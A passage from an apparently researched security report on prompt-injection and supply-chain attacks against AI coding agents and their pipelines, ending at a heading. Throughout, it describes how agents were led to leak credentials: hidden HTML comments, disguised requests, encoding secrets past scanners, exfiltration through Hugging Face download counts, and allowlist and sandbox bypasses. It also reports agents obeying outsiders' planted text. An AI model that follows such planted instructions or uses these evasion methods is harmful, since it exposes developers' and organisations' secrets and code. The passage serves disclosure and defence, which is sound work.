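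The figures also cannot be used to estimate how often attacks happen or succeed. SC Media repeats hackerbot-claw's claim to have scanned nearly 47,391 repositories, but hackerbot-claw attacked only nine, presumably because they looked vulnerable. Its high success rate against those nine is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against the average project. Microsoft does not say how many attempts it saw, so its examples cannot show whether such attacks are common.

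## Malicious packages, extensions and plugins aimed at developers' AI tools

During the February 2026 attack on Trivy, someone also published a tampered version of the project's editor extension, which tried to use the AI assistants on developers' computers. In 2025, attackers had altered releases of two other developer tools, Amazon Q and Nx, for the same purpose.

An assistant on a developer's machine can usually read the developer's files and run commands with the developer's permissions. That may give it access to an employer's internal systems as well as the current project, which is often far more than a triage agent can access.

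In all three incidents, malicious software already on the machine tried to start the assistant and give it instructions. These instructions took the place of the developer's request, so the assistant had less basis for treating them as malicious than a triage agent has for text in an issue. But software that can start an assistant can often steal files by itself, so it is hard to say how much the AI added to the harm.

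### The altered Amazon Q extension

The VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, had nearly one million installs. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that malicious code from an outside GitHub account entered the extension's public source code on 13 July 2025. Four days later, Amazon released the malicious code to users in version 1.84.0.

AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, says in its security bulletin that the attacker used an access token to add the code, which the release process then included automatically. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* instead attributes the compromise to what looked like a careless process for accepting pull requests from strangers. AWS was in a better position to know, but in both accounts nobody caught the change before it shipped.

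The injected code was meant to give Amazon Q's command-line tool instructions to delete data, but a syntax error prevented it from calling the tool. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the incident's entry in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, describes the code as "inert". Amazon says the attack affected no customer resources. Because the assistant never received the instructions, the incident doesn't show whether it would have followed them.

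According to SC Media, the attacker said the code was defective on purpose, as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security. That may be true, but an attacker who had made a mistake could say the same. A working version would have reached the same users through the same official release. The attacker is therefore known to have compromised Amazon's release process, but only to have attempted to misuse the AI tool.

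AWS was slow to say plainly that users had received malicious code. Its first statement, on 23 July, referred to an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification", but AWS now acknowledges in its bulletin that the code reached users. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The CVE entry advises users to remove every copy of 1.84.0, even though the malicious code in it did not work.

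### The Nx packages that put AI assistants to work

Nx is a build system that developers use to assemble and test their software. It had 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025), a report for the security company Socket. On 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing malicious versions of Nx and some of its supporting packages. StepSecurity says the attack began at about 10:32 p.m. UTC and the versions stayed available for just over five hours.

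The attackers got in through an ordinary workflow flaw, without manipulating an AI agent. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* traces the entry to an injection flaw that Nx introduced on 21 August. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* explains that three days later, the attackers altered a workflow so that it sent them the project's npm publish token.

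The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, a step that Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes as a new discovery method. It told any assistant it found to list sensitive files, using a mode that skips permission prompts. The malware then posted what it collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

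StepSecurity calls this the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply-chain attack. Snyk calls it "likely one of the first". The Amazon Q attacker had tried something similar a month earlier, so StepSecurity's claim is true only if failed attempts don't count.

Datadog's *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that researchers confirmed the first phase leaked more than 2,000 unique secrets. An early count by the security company Wiz, relayed by BeyondMachines, found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. Removing the packages from npm could not prevent this second phase, because the attackers already had the tokens.

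The Nx compromise is confirmed, but how far the assistants complied is much less clear. Snyk says that the malware "weaponized" them, which describes the attackers' aim but not how often it worked. The official advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) summarises, says that the malicious code scanned the file system and collected credentials, and doesn't mention AI. Some of those secrets would probably have leaked from machines with no assistant installed, so the number of leaked secrets doesn't show how much of the damage the assistants caused.

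### The tampered Trivy extension

The attackers who altered Trivy's editor extension relied more heavily on AI. The security vendor Aviatrix says they uploaded version 1.8.12 to OpenVSX on 27 February 2026 and version 1.8.13 the next day. Robert writes in *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* that they uploaded them using the access token stolen in the wider attack on Trivy.

Plushcap's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, which summarizes Socket's investigation, notes that the malicious code was missing from the extension's public repository. The attackers had altered only the packaged copy that people installed, so even a careful user could not have found the code by reading the published source.

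That copy tried to start five assistants: Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. As with Nx, it ran them in highly permissive modes. According to HEAL Security, the instructions in version 1.8.12 ran to about 2,000 words and told the assistant to search for credentials, financial records and private communications, and to send out what it found by every available channel, including email. Those in version 1.8.13 told it to collect only system information and login tokens, and to publish them in a repository on the victim's GitHub account.

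The attackers probably made the change because an assistant following the earlier instructions might have sent the data somewhere they could not read it, whereas anyone can search GitHub for a public repository. The model may also have been less likely to refuse the narrower request.

It is unclear whether any assistant complied. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), which reproduces findings from Google's open-source security team, says that the extension "attempts to run various AI tools". Socket says that the tools could have created a repository with the data. Neither establishes that anyone lost anything. The tampered release is a confirmed compromise, as with Amazon Q, but the misuse of the assistants is better treated as an observed attempt.

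OpenVSX no longer offered version 1.8.12 or 1.8.13 after 28 February, when Socket reported the problem. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, advises users to uninstall the extension immediately and replace any secrets it could have reached. But it lists only 1.8.12, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23503* (2026) says nobody had identified any other affected release. Socket and OSV list 1.8.13 as malicious too. Someone who checked only the official record might therefore have kept 1.8.13 installed.

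Positive Technologies also gives the extension the maximum severity score of 10, which reflects what it could have done on a user's machine rather than any known harm.

### A repository with no visibly malicious code

Just asking an assistant to set up someone else's project can also be dangerous. Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI, published a demonstration with Claude Code on 25 June 2026. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes it as a proof of concept.

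Researchers had Claude Code set up a project from a normal-looking repository. The agent trusted the project's setup notes and, later, an error message that suggested a fix. It applied the fix with the developer's permissions. The fix fetched a hostile command from outside the repository and ran it, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

SecurityWeek stresses that the repository itself contained no malicious code or instructions. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* adds that scanners, human reviewers and the agent would all have missed the attack, because the hostile command appeared only once the setup was running. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is therefore misleading when it says that attackers embed "hidden prompts"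 in the repository.

Most reports nonetheless call this indirect prompt injection, which is reasonable because an outsider's text led the agent to act. But the text was ordinary technical advice, so a filter for suspicious instructions would have little to detect, and a model trained to refuse obvious attacks might not refuse. A developer working by hand could easily fall for the same trick, but would at least have a chance to look at the suggested fix before trying it.

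Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* says that almost every coding agent is susceptible. This is plausible because agents routinely follow setup notes, but a demonstration with Claude Code cannot establish it. Some evidence from real use also supports the claim. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, discusses researchers who traced installations of untrusted code and found that the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, said that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

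No single patch is likely to fix this, because an agent can hardly set up a project without running some of its code. Vendors can more easily fix flaws that let a project run commands as soon as someone opens it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes one such flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. A hostile project could run commands automatically once the user told the editor to trust it. AWS fixed this in version 1.65.0 of that software. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight related flaws across seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched when the article appeared in September.

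### Plugin4Shell and the check that four agents skipped

Developers can extend a coding agent with plugins, which may contain both code and instructions for the agent. They often get plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that tells the agent where to download each one. A plugin's owner could change it after a review, so marketplaces can pin the plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in its repository.

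On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR showed that this protection did not work in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. The substituted code would have the same access as the developer running the agent.

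Plugin4Shell is a verification flaw in the harness that installs the plugin, not a prompt injection, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would be just as exposed. The fix is much simpler than any known defence against prompt injection. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a single line that compares the downloaded code with the pin and stops if they differ.

The flaw still matters for prompt injection, because an agent treats a plugin's instructions as guidance its user has chosen to install. A company might sensibly have someone read those instructions once and then pin the approved version. An attacker could use the flaw to replace the approved instructions with hostile ones, and the agent would load them with the same trust. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) therefore recommends treating the agent itself as untrusted code that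 an adversary can steer.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything once the plugin is installed. The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository, perhaps by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over a project that has changed hands. AIR's earlier research suggests that this obstacle is not large. The company reports that 925 skills, a similar kind of add-on, had been hijacked through takeovers of their underlying repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

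That earlier work also casts doubt on AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. AIR has a commercial interest in making the flaw sound dramatic, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and says that customers of both were unaffected. Its figure of "millions" of vulnerable agents describes how many people might have been exposed and is not evidence that anyone attacked them.

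AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account of the vendors' responses with the vendors' own pages in late September.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The changelog lists the new check |
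| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly, but readers of the release notes could not tell that the update was urgent. Digital Matters also found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four vendors, so a company that relies on those notices could have missed the problem.

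Marketplaces can reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because the agent itself has to perform the missing check. Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it is retiring the tool. Digital Matters advises users of all four agents to restrict who can add plugin sources and to track which repositories their pinned plugins come from. Those precautions are the main protection for people who use Gemini CLI with plugins, unless they switch to another agent.

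## Disclosed flaws that exposed pipeline credentials

Plugin4Shell affected the harnesses that developers run on their own machines. Researchers have found comparable flaws in the harnesses that run agents in CI/CD pipelines, where a stranger may be able to exploit them just by opening an issue. Between December 2025 and August 2026, they published several demonstrations in which outside text led a pipeline agent to reveal credentials.

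Each demonstration shows that an attack can work with one particular model and set of tools, permissions and settings. It does not show how many projects share that setup or whether anyone has stolen anything. Some of these attacks exploited a defect in the vendor's product and could have worked against users who followed the instructions, while others worked only where a project had switched off a protection.

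### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 Aikido gave the name PromptPwnd to a pattern it had found in GitHub and GitLab pipelines. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows that copied text from issues, pull requests or commit messages into an agent's prompt and gave the agent powerful credentials and tools. The article covers Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference.

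Daelman gives a full demonstration only for Google. The company's Gemini CLI repository had a triage agent that any GitHub user could start by opening an issue. The agent had access to a key for the Gemini service, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could change issues and pull requests.

Google's workflow had a standard defence against script injection, but the model still read the issue's text. The workflow also limited the agent to a few commands for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Those commands were still enough to leak credentials, because anyone can read a public issue. In the test, the agent followed instructions in an issue and wrote its credentials into the same issue.

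Daelman ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so Google lost no secrets. Aikido's summary still calls it the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline. The article later describes it more cautiously as one of the first verified cases. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

The other three products were at risk mainly when users changed their settings. Daelman found that if a project let outsiders start Claude Code Action, as Cline did, an attacker could "almost always" obtain a privileged repository token. This held even if the workflow kept the outsider's text out of the prompt, because the agent could fetch the text with its own tools. Codex was exposed only if a user both let anyone start the agent and turned off a default limit on its rights over the runner. GitHub AI Inference, which is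 closer to a service for querying a model than a full agent, was exposed only if a project enabled an optional connection to GitHub's tools.

CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that the vulnerability "affects most major commercial AI coding apps", which makes it sound more like a defect in each product than it was.

Aikido's figure of at least five affected Fortune 500 companies is also hard to interpret. Aikido, which sells a scanner for the problem, was withholding details while it helped others fix their workflows. It had confirmed a usable attack in only some of the workflows it found, and some could be started only by a project's own collaborators. The figure is good evidence that the pattern had reached large companies, but it does not show how many of them a stranger could have attacked.

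### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three agents, developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called it Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have hacked. Here GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attacker needed no server. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's account, gives these results:

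| Agent | Outside text it trusted | What it revealed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic key and a repository token | Blocked one command and revised the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini key | Added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | No specific fix announced |

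The Google entry in the last column comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan updated SecurityWeek on the vendors' responses.

Claude Code Security Review, a separate product from Claude Code Action, checks pull requests for security problems. Anthropic had set no limit on the tools its agent could use, and the agent's process inherited every credential in the workflow. In the test, the agent presented the secrets as a security finding in a comment on the pull request. The secrets also appeared in the workflow's log, which an attacker could check without drawing attention to the pull request.

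Outsiders could not have done this to every project, because GitHub's default limits on pull requests from forks would leave the agent little to steal. Projects are at risk when they use pull_request_target, which OODA Loop says most AI agents need for access to secrets. Anthropic had shipped an agent with too much access, but a project usually also had to make an unsafe choice before an outsider could exploit it. GitHub's limits did not hinder the Gemini attack, because they do not cover issues and comments.

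GitHub's agent had the most protection. Copilot takes an issue that someone assigns to it, writes code and proposes the result as a pull request. Besides relying on the model's training and instructions, GitHub had added three protections to the environment where the agent ran:

- **Environment filtering** removed sensitive values from the shell where the agent ran commands. Other programs on the same runner kept them, and the agent could inspect those programs.
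- **Secret scanning** checked the agent's changes for text that looked like a credential. The agent had put the credentials into a different form, which the scanner did not recognise.
- **A network firewall** blocked connections to unapproved sites. It had to allow GitHub itself, so the credentials left in the agent's own pull request.

The attacker could not start Copilot directly, so someone on the project had to assign the issue to it. That person would have seen only a harmless request, because the attacker's instructions were in an HTML comment, as in one of the real attempts Microsoft saw.

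GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation". This looks like a product defect, since the maintainer in the demonstration only had to use Copilot normally.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical but replied that its security review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Guan had reported it in October 2025, two months before Aikido published PromptPwnd. Guan argues that Anthropic's fix was too narrow because other commands could do the same job as the blocked one, and that Google's warnings left the agent's tools unchanged. Both points are reasonable,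 but Guan did not attempt to fully bypass Anthropic's fix.

Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across several vendors' agents. PromptPwnd had already named four products, but Daelman published a full test of only one, so the claim is fair.

### Google's ignored restrictions

The day after Guan's article appeared, Pillar Security told Google about another leak. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a triage agent on Draco, a public Google repository. Anyone could start the agent by opening an issue, and it used tools without human approval.

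Lisichkin ran this test live by opening an issue on Google's own repository, and the agent wrote a Gemini key and cloud login credentials into the public text of the issue. Pillar immediately blanked the text and reported the leak, and Google dealt with it in less than a day. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the agent ran with Google's own instructions and real secrets. Lisichkin says the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name but complied with a request that did not mention secrets.

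Pillar found the same flaw in the repository for Gemini CLI, and the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories. The maintainers of Gemini CLI had deliberately withheld the repository token from the agent, but an earlier workflow step had saved a copy on the runner's disk, where the agent could read it. In its own copy of the workflows, Pillar relaxed the agent's instructions so that it would cooperate, then showed that the token could lead to control of Gemini CLI's code.

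Part of the cause was a defect in Gemini CLI. Users could give the program an allowlist of the only commands it could run. According to Google's advisory, carried in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), the program ignored the details of this list when it ran in the mode that approves every action automatically. A workflow configured to permit one harmless command therefore permitted every command. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort issues filed by strangers, so maintainers who followed its advice could still be exposed.

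The same advisory covers a second defect, which Lisichkin credits to Elad Meged of Novee Security. When Gemini CLI ran in a pipeline, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded any settings there, without review, a sandbox or the user's consent (The Hacker News, 2026). If the workflow had fetched an outsider's pull request, the outsider could supply those settings and run code on the machine. A more resistant model would not have prevented this attack, because it did not depend on persuading the model.

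Google disabled the vulnerable workflow in several repositories on 17 April, a day after Pillar's report. On 24 April it published the advisory and fixed both defects with the release of Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. Most workflows received the new version of Gemini CLI automatically, but projects that had specified an older one had to update it themselves. Gemini CLI now also requires users to explicitly mark a pipeline's folder as trusted, which is safer, though a maintainer could still trust a folder that holds a stranger's files.

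Google Cloud issued CVE-2026-12537 for these defects on 24 June, two months after the fix (MITRE, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows*, 2026). Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links this number to the whole April advisory. But *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers only the trusted folder and leaves out the ignored allowlist. Someone who read only that entry might think a workflow was safe as long as it never fetched an outsider's files.

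The severity scores also differ. INCIBE lists the maximum of 10 under version 4 of the standard scoring system and 7.8 under version 3, while Google's advisory gives 10 under version 3.

### The file reader outside Claude Code's sandbox

On 29 April Microsoft reported a gap in a protection that Anthropic had built into Claude Code Action for projects that let outsiders start the agent. For those projects, the action automatically removed credentials from the environment where the agent ran shell commands. It also supported running those commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach.

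The agent's file-reading tool did not have the same isolation. It ran inside the main program, which still held the key for Anthropic's service and possibly other pipeline credentials. An outsider who could influence the agent through an issue, pull request description or comment could therefore ask it to read the key with this tool instead of running a command.

Microsoft tested this in a lab workflow that people without write access could start, which ensured that Anthropic's protection was active. The agent read and revealed the key. The planted text disguised the request's purpose and told the agent to alter the key. This got the key past both the model's tendency to withhold credentials and GitHub's scanner. A real attacker would also have needed a way to collect the result, such as a public comment, a web request or a visible log. Whether one is available depends on how each project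 sets up its workflow.

Users and Anthropic share responsibility for this exposure. Anthropic warns against opening the agent to strangers, but it offered a protection for users who did, and that protection did not cover one of the agent's basic tools. A maintainer who relied on it had reason to think the key was out of reach.

Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which refuses to read certain sensitive system files. The fix closes the route that Microsoft found, but it relies on Anthropic having identified every file that needs blocking.

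Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model test a running copy from the outside, but an hour of automated testing produced nothing useful. They found the gap after giving the model the code of the action and its underlying software, and directing the search themselves.

### The flaws presented at Black Hat

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Meged described flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted issue could be enough to compromise a workflow. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested the agents on the vendors' own repositories with default settings. This made it hard to blame the results on careless users.

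Some of what made headlines in August was already known. Google had fixed its part in April, and Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-54316 dates from 17 June, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, describes three rounds between Meged and Anthropic, the last of which was that CVE. In the first, an issue on Anthropic's own repository led Claude Code Action to send out its repository token, Anthropic key and other workflow secrets. The action approved some commands in advance because nobody is present to approve them when a pipeline runs. Anthropic had written 23 checks to catch dangerous commands, but they missed an ordinary-looking one that could start another program. The notes do not explain how an outsider got past the action's usual requirement for write access.

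Anthropic then removed most of the agent's command access. But Claude Code still automatically approved a list of commands for reading files. A second list, meant to confine those commands to the project's folder, omitted several of them, so Meged could read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier. Meged then read the credentials and published them through the action's own reporting feature, and Anthropic blocked that route.

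The third attack needed a new way to get the secrets out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 websites without asking permission, mainly so that it could read documentation. One of them was Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and see how often people download them. An attacker could make the agent request particular files there, then work out a secret from the changes in the download counts.

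MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, shows why this was a product defect. Anthropic had approved the whole site rather than selected pages, and the approval applied even when a user had restricted the agent's tools. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

The flaw has a medium severity rating of 6.0 in the record, although news reports called Meged's findings critical. The difference is reasonable because the flaw only provided a way to send a secret out. An attacker also had to plant text that the agent would follow and find a secret the agent could read. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" when the record appeared on 23 June, but a theft by this route would have looked like ordinary downloads and might have gone unnoticed.

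Meged's OpenAI example had a different weakness. A workflow in one of the company's repositories used Codex in two stages to handle possible duplicate issues. The first stage read an issue submitted by a stranger and had no repository token. The workflow then ran a fixed check on that stage's answer before the second stage used a token to apply a label.

Both stages worked in the same folder, so the first could leave an AGENTS.md file there that the second would load as guidance from the project's owner. The check examined only the answer, so it did not catch the file. OpenAI split the stages into two jobs, each with its own copy of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to its protected files. The shared folder was a mistake in OpenAI's own workflow, so other projects using Codex did not necessarily have the problem.

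In Google's case, the notes describe an agent that bypassed its allowlist and read secrets still held by another program on the runner. Lisichkin credits Pillar with the allowlist finding and Meged with only the trusted-folder finding. The advisory credits both researchers without separating their contributions, and it seems likely that each found a way past the allowlist.

### A fix that depended on the setting's name

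Google's April fix did not protect every workflow that had an allowlist. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *A WIF Of Fresh Access* that the repaired Gemini CLI enforced the list only under the setting's newer name. Google's own triage workflows still used the old name, so Gemini CLI ignored their lists and allowed every command. A stranger's issue could again lead the agent to run arbitrary code.

The repository token was no longer on the disk, because Google had changed the step that left it there. But the runner still had a file for logging in to a Google Cloud account. That account could impersonate others in the same cloud project, including one that could edit most of the project's contents.

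That excessive permission came from a setup script that Google supplied to users of its GitHub action. An organisation that followed Google's instructions could have given an attacker the same route into its own cloud project if strangers could reach its agent. Lisichkin does not say how many organisations were exposed in this way. Google said its own affected project was a sandbox created for Gemini CLI triage, which suggests that an attacker would have gained less there than the permissions implied.

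Lisichkin tested the attack on a laboratory copy of the workflow. An early version used only the tools Google had meant to allow, and asked the agent to repeat the login credential, a token more than 3,000 characters long, in small pieces. The agent produced about 900 characters before it lost track. The full attack became practical when an AI tool Lisichkin was using for the research happened to try a forbidden command and it worked.

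For the complete demonstration, Lisichkin again relaxed the agent's instructions so that it would reliably attempt the attack. The demonstration proved that the permissions allowed an attack to get from an issue to the cloud project, but it did not measure how often the agent would have obeyed under Google's original instructions. Lisichkin argues that an attacker could practise the attack on a private copy until it worked. That is plausible, since Google's workflow files are public and the agent on Draco had already obeyed an outsider without having its instructions relaxed.

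Pillar reported the problem on 11 June, and Google had made its first fixes by 17 June. Google tightened the tool restrictions, hid the login file from the agent and changed the script to grant a narrower permission. Organisations that had already run the old script would still need to check their cloud accounts, because correcting the script does not withdraw permissions already granted.

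## Disclosed flaws in AI companies' own release pipelines

Pillar's work on Gemini CLI showed how an issue filed by a stranger might give them control of an AI company's own code. Two other disclosures in 2026 described similar routes, one into Anthropic's Claude Code Action and the other into the npm package for OpenAI's Codex. Thousands of projects run Claude Code Action in their pipelines, and developers install Codex on their own machines, so a single altered release of either could have spread widely. Neither disclosure reports a malicious release, and the researchers demonstrated their attacks in their own test environments.

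### The check that let every app through

By default, Claude Code Action is supposed to start only for users with write access to the repository. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found that the action's check let through every GitHub App, whatever the app's permissions (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026). GitHub Apps are automated accounts through which programs act on GitHub.

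The exception meant that an outsider could get past the check by posting through an app. A project's administrators choose which apps to install, but anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue on any public repository, even one where it isn't installed.

The action runs in two modes. In tag mode, Claude responds when someone mentions it. In agent mode, it carries out a task that the maintainers wrote in advance, such as sorting each new issue. Only tag mode had a second check, which verified that the account belonged to a human.

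The flaw put public projects at direct risk if they had an agent-mode workflow that a stranger's issue or pull request could start. Anthropic had such workflows in at least two of its own repositories, the one for Claude Code and the one for the action itself. The workflow that Anthropic's setup creates runs in tag mode, so a project with only that workflow was not open to this bypass. RyotaK writes that the flaw could have compromised any repository using the action, but those without an exposed agent-mode workflow were at risk only indirectly.

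### How an issue could lead to write access

The triage agent in the Claude Code repository read new issues and had permission to edit them. RyotaK reproduced this setup in test repositories and planted text in an issue that led the agent to read the runner's credentials and write them into the issue, where anyone could see them. Claude Code blocked the simplest ways of reading those credentials, but RyotaK thinks this makes attacks harder without reliably preventing them.

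The most important stolen credential by far was one that lets a workflow prove its identity to outside services. Claude Code Action uses it to request a token from Anthropic's servers for the Claude GitHub App, which maintainers install along with the action. The token grants write access to the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

A maintainer could easily miss that the workflow created by Anthropic's setup can change the repository's code. The listed permissions give the ordinary repository token read-only access to the code, but the action obtains a second token while running, and that token can change it. Cline's triage workflow was misleading in much the same way.

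### Why one altered action would reach every project

An attacker with a token for the action's own repository could have changed the action itself. As with Trivy's components, workflows usually call the action by a version label and run whatever code the label points to. This lets Anthropic deliver a fix without asking thousands of maintainers to edit their files, but an attacker could have used the same mechanism to deliver malicious code.

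The altered action would have run with each project's pipeline credentials, including at least a key for an AI service and often the app's powerful token. The attacker would not have needed to mislead any more agents. Letting only maintainers start Claude would not have made a project safer, because the hostile code would have been in the harness they started. Pinning the action to a specific commit would have helped, at least until the project next updated the pin.

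Wang and colleagues found 5,212 workflows that used Anthropic's Claude Code Action, more than ten times the number that used OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic's other repositories also use the action, so the attack could have reached them too.

The final step is the least certain. RyotaK used the flaw to add a test commit to a repository, but did not compromise any of Anthropic's. Datadog had rules that stopped hackerbot-claw from pushing directly to its main branches. Similar rules on the action's repository might have slowed an attacker down, but tests on a researcher's own repositories cannot show whether they would have.

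### An official example open to everyone

While studying the bypass, RyotaK noticed that outsiders often did not need it. Anthropic had published an example issue-triage workflow that let any GitHub user start the agent, and it used the same setting for the triage agent in its Claude Code repository. This setting may explain how Meged's issue on an Anthropic repository could start the agent there.

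Anthropic's documentation warned against using the setting for anything riskier than labelling, but RyotaK argues that even labelling was unsafe. Permission to write to issues also lets an attacker edit or delete other people's issues. The workflow also needs a key for Anthropic's service, which is valuable to an attacker. By default, the action posted a summary of its work on a public page, so even an agent with no other way to send data out could leak what it had read.

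The ability to edit other people's issues was dangerous because many projects have more than one workflow. A stranger could use the open triage agent to obtain a token that could edit issues, then wait for a maintainer to ask Claude for help in one. If the stranger changed the issue before Claude fetched it, Claude, running as a second agent in another workflow, would read the new text as the maintainer's request. The stranger could then use the second agent's credentials to gain control of the code.

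The flaw was that the first workflow, which outsiders could trigger, could change what the second workflow would read. The first had few permissions of its own, and only maintainers could trigger the more privileged second workflow, so someone reviewing them separately could have defended both.

RyotaK says many projects inherited the open setting from Anthropic's example, but gives no count. Cline's triage agent had the same setting, though nobody has shown that Cline copied it from the example. The malicious issue at Cline appeared 11 days after RyotaK reported the example to Anthropic. A faster correction would probably not have protected Cline, because it had already set up its workflow and given its agent much broader tools than the example did.

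### A quick fix and a slow one

RyotaK reported the app bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by adding the human-account check to agent mode. By default, apps can no longer start the action.

The problems with the open example took much longer to fix. RyotaK reported them on 17 January, and several rounds of fixes and new bypasses followed between February and April. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and restricted a command that the agent could have used to send secrets to an outside server. It also made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started, which blocked the attack through two workflows.

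Another change removed credentials from the environment of any program that Claude Code starts. This appears to be the protection that Microsoft bypassed in April.

The bypass was quicker to fix because it came from a mistaken rule about who could start the agent, which one extra check corrected. No equivalent check can protect projects that deliberately open their agent to strangers. For those projects, Anthropic could only close the routes through which a misled agent might leak information, and researchers kept finding more.

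A user's mistake can also be hard to tell from a defect in the product. In February Tenable (2026) reported a separate flaw, in which the action loaded hostile settings from a pull request. An automated reply from the bug bounty platform called it a configuration issue, but Anthropic later fixed it in version 1.0.78 of the action. RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 as containing the fixes for the bypass and the example.

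Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 (high severity) and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for the further bypasses. RyotaK considers rewards for supply-chain research too low given the damage such flaws could do.

RyotaK also reports finding around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. These apply to the coding agent in general and are not necessarily ways to poison the action. The count is RyotaK's own and is not broken down by severity. Even so, it is a good reason to follow RyotaK's advice not to open the agent to strangers at all, however limited its permissions. That advice is stricter than Anthropic's documentation.

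The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had used the route through Anthropic's own action against a live target. However, RyotaK notes that attackers had already exploited variants of the open setting, and names Cline as an example.

### The Codex issue labeller

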